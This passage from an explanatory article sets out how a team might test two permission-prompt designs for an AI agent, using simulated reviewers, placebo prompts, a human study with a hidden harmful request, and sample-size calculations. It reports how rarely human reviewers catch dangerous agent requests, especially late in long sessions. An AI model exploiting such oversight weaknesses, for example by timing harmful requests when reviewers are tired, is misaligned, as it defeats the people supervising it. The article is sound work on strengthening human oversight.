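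Missing context causes a different kind of false alarm. Uploading code to a shared repository is routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public. The developer usually knows which it is, but Anthropic had to give its classifier that information. A simulated developer without it might refuse a harmless upload that a real one would approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly found that practitioners' permission decisions depend on the task and environment as well as the requested action.

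### A test of the two email prompts

Suppose a team wants to replace design A with design B, which adds the warning about raw invoice rows. The team could proceed in five steps.

**1. The team should specify the decision and the cost of errors before it sees any results.** Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, a leak costs $1,000, and holding up a harmless request costs $20. If design B raises the catch rate by 10 percentage points, it prevents one leak per 1,000 requests and saves $1,000. Suppose its prompt also takes 17 seconds longer to read, the difference between the fullest and briefest prompts in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Reading 1,000 prompts then takes another 4.7 hours, which costs about $280 at $60 an hour and reduces the saving to about $720. Each percentage-point drop in approvals of harmless requests costs about $200, so the team can accept a drop of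 up to 3.6 points.

**2. The team should check the simulator against past human studies.** The four prompts Hossain and colleagues tested and the three permission designs Yan tested are natural choices. The team should decide in advance how close the simulated results must be to the human ones, and look at both approval rates.

The check should include designs that made no difference to people, because a simulator that reacts to every change will correctly show an effect for any design that had one. Such designs are hard to find. For example, the study by Hossain and colleagues was too small to show that its two fullest prompts worked equally well.

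The team can partly fill this gap with a placebo, a third version of the prompt whose extra sentence is as long as design B's but gives only the file's size and date. If simulated reviewers refuse the email as often with the placebo as with B, they are probably reacting to the extra text rather than the warning.

**3. Simulated sessions should be long, with rare harmful requests.** Each simulated participant should have a main task, such as closing the month's accounts, and answer about 60 requests, including one harmful request at a random point. The model needs the whole session in its context, because habituation depends on earlier prompts. If the model's catch rate stays level while people's falls, the team can't use the simulation to predict behaviour late in a session, but can still use it to look for faults in the prompts.

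**4. Varying the model and the persona.** The team can run the simulation on three models from different developers, testing each without personas, with demographic personas, and with personas based on real users' past decisions. This gives nine versions. If design B wins in all nine, it is a good candidate for the human study. If the designs' ranking changes between versions, the simulation hasn't shown which design is better, and the team shouldn't pick the version that gives the answer it hoped for.

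**5. The team runs a human study with a hidden harmful request.** Participants should be people who use such agents, and they should work on something they care about finishing. The team randomly assigns each participant to A or B and replaces the text of one prompt, at a random point, with the harmful request. Approving it does nothing, as in Anthropic's experiment. Afterwards the team tells participants what it did.

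In the instructions, Yan told participants that their job was "like supervising a new assistant". This suited a study of deliberate supervision, but in a study of ordinary use the same wording might make people watch the prompts more closely than they normally would. One harmful request per person is enough, because anyone who spots the first will look out for a second.

### How many people the human study needs

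The required number depends on the smallest improvement the team wants to be able to detect. Anthropic's testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands, so suppose that design A has the same catch rate and the team wants to detect a rise to 24% with design B. With the usual two-sided significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, the number of people per design is roughly

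*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.24 − 0.14)² ≈ 237.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The table uses a slightly more exact formula, which gives 241, so the team needs about 480 people in all.

| Catch rate with A | Catch rate with B | People per design, 80% power | People per design, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 24% | 241 | 322 |
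| 14% | 19% | 864 | 1,157 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 | 582 |

Detecting a 5-point improvement instead of a 10-point one requires more than three times as many people. The last row is for a team that cares most about tired users and always places the harmful request after 50 or more others. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of harmful requests placed that late. A study with only 40 people per design would detect a rise from 14% to 24% about one time in five.

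Predictions from simulated participants might reduce these numbers slightly. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) seeks statistical tests that benefit from accurate predictions and remain reliable when predictions are poor. A team that doesn't yet know how accurate its predictions are should recruit the full number.

The same study can measure legitimate approvals much more precisely, because each person answers dozens of harmless requests. The team should calculate each person's approval rate and then compare the averages for the two designs, since one person's answers aren't independent of each other. If those rates have a standard deviation of six points, 241 people per design are enough to measure the difference between A and B to within about 1.1 points. That is precise enough to apply the 3.6-point limit from the first step.

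Some participants may turn the prompts off. The team should keep these participants in the results for the design they were assigned and count the harmful request as approved if it would have gone through without a prompt. Otherwise, a design that annoys people into switching it off could appear to have the better catch rate.
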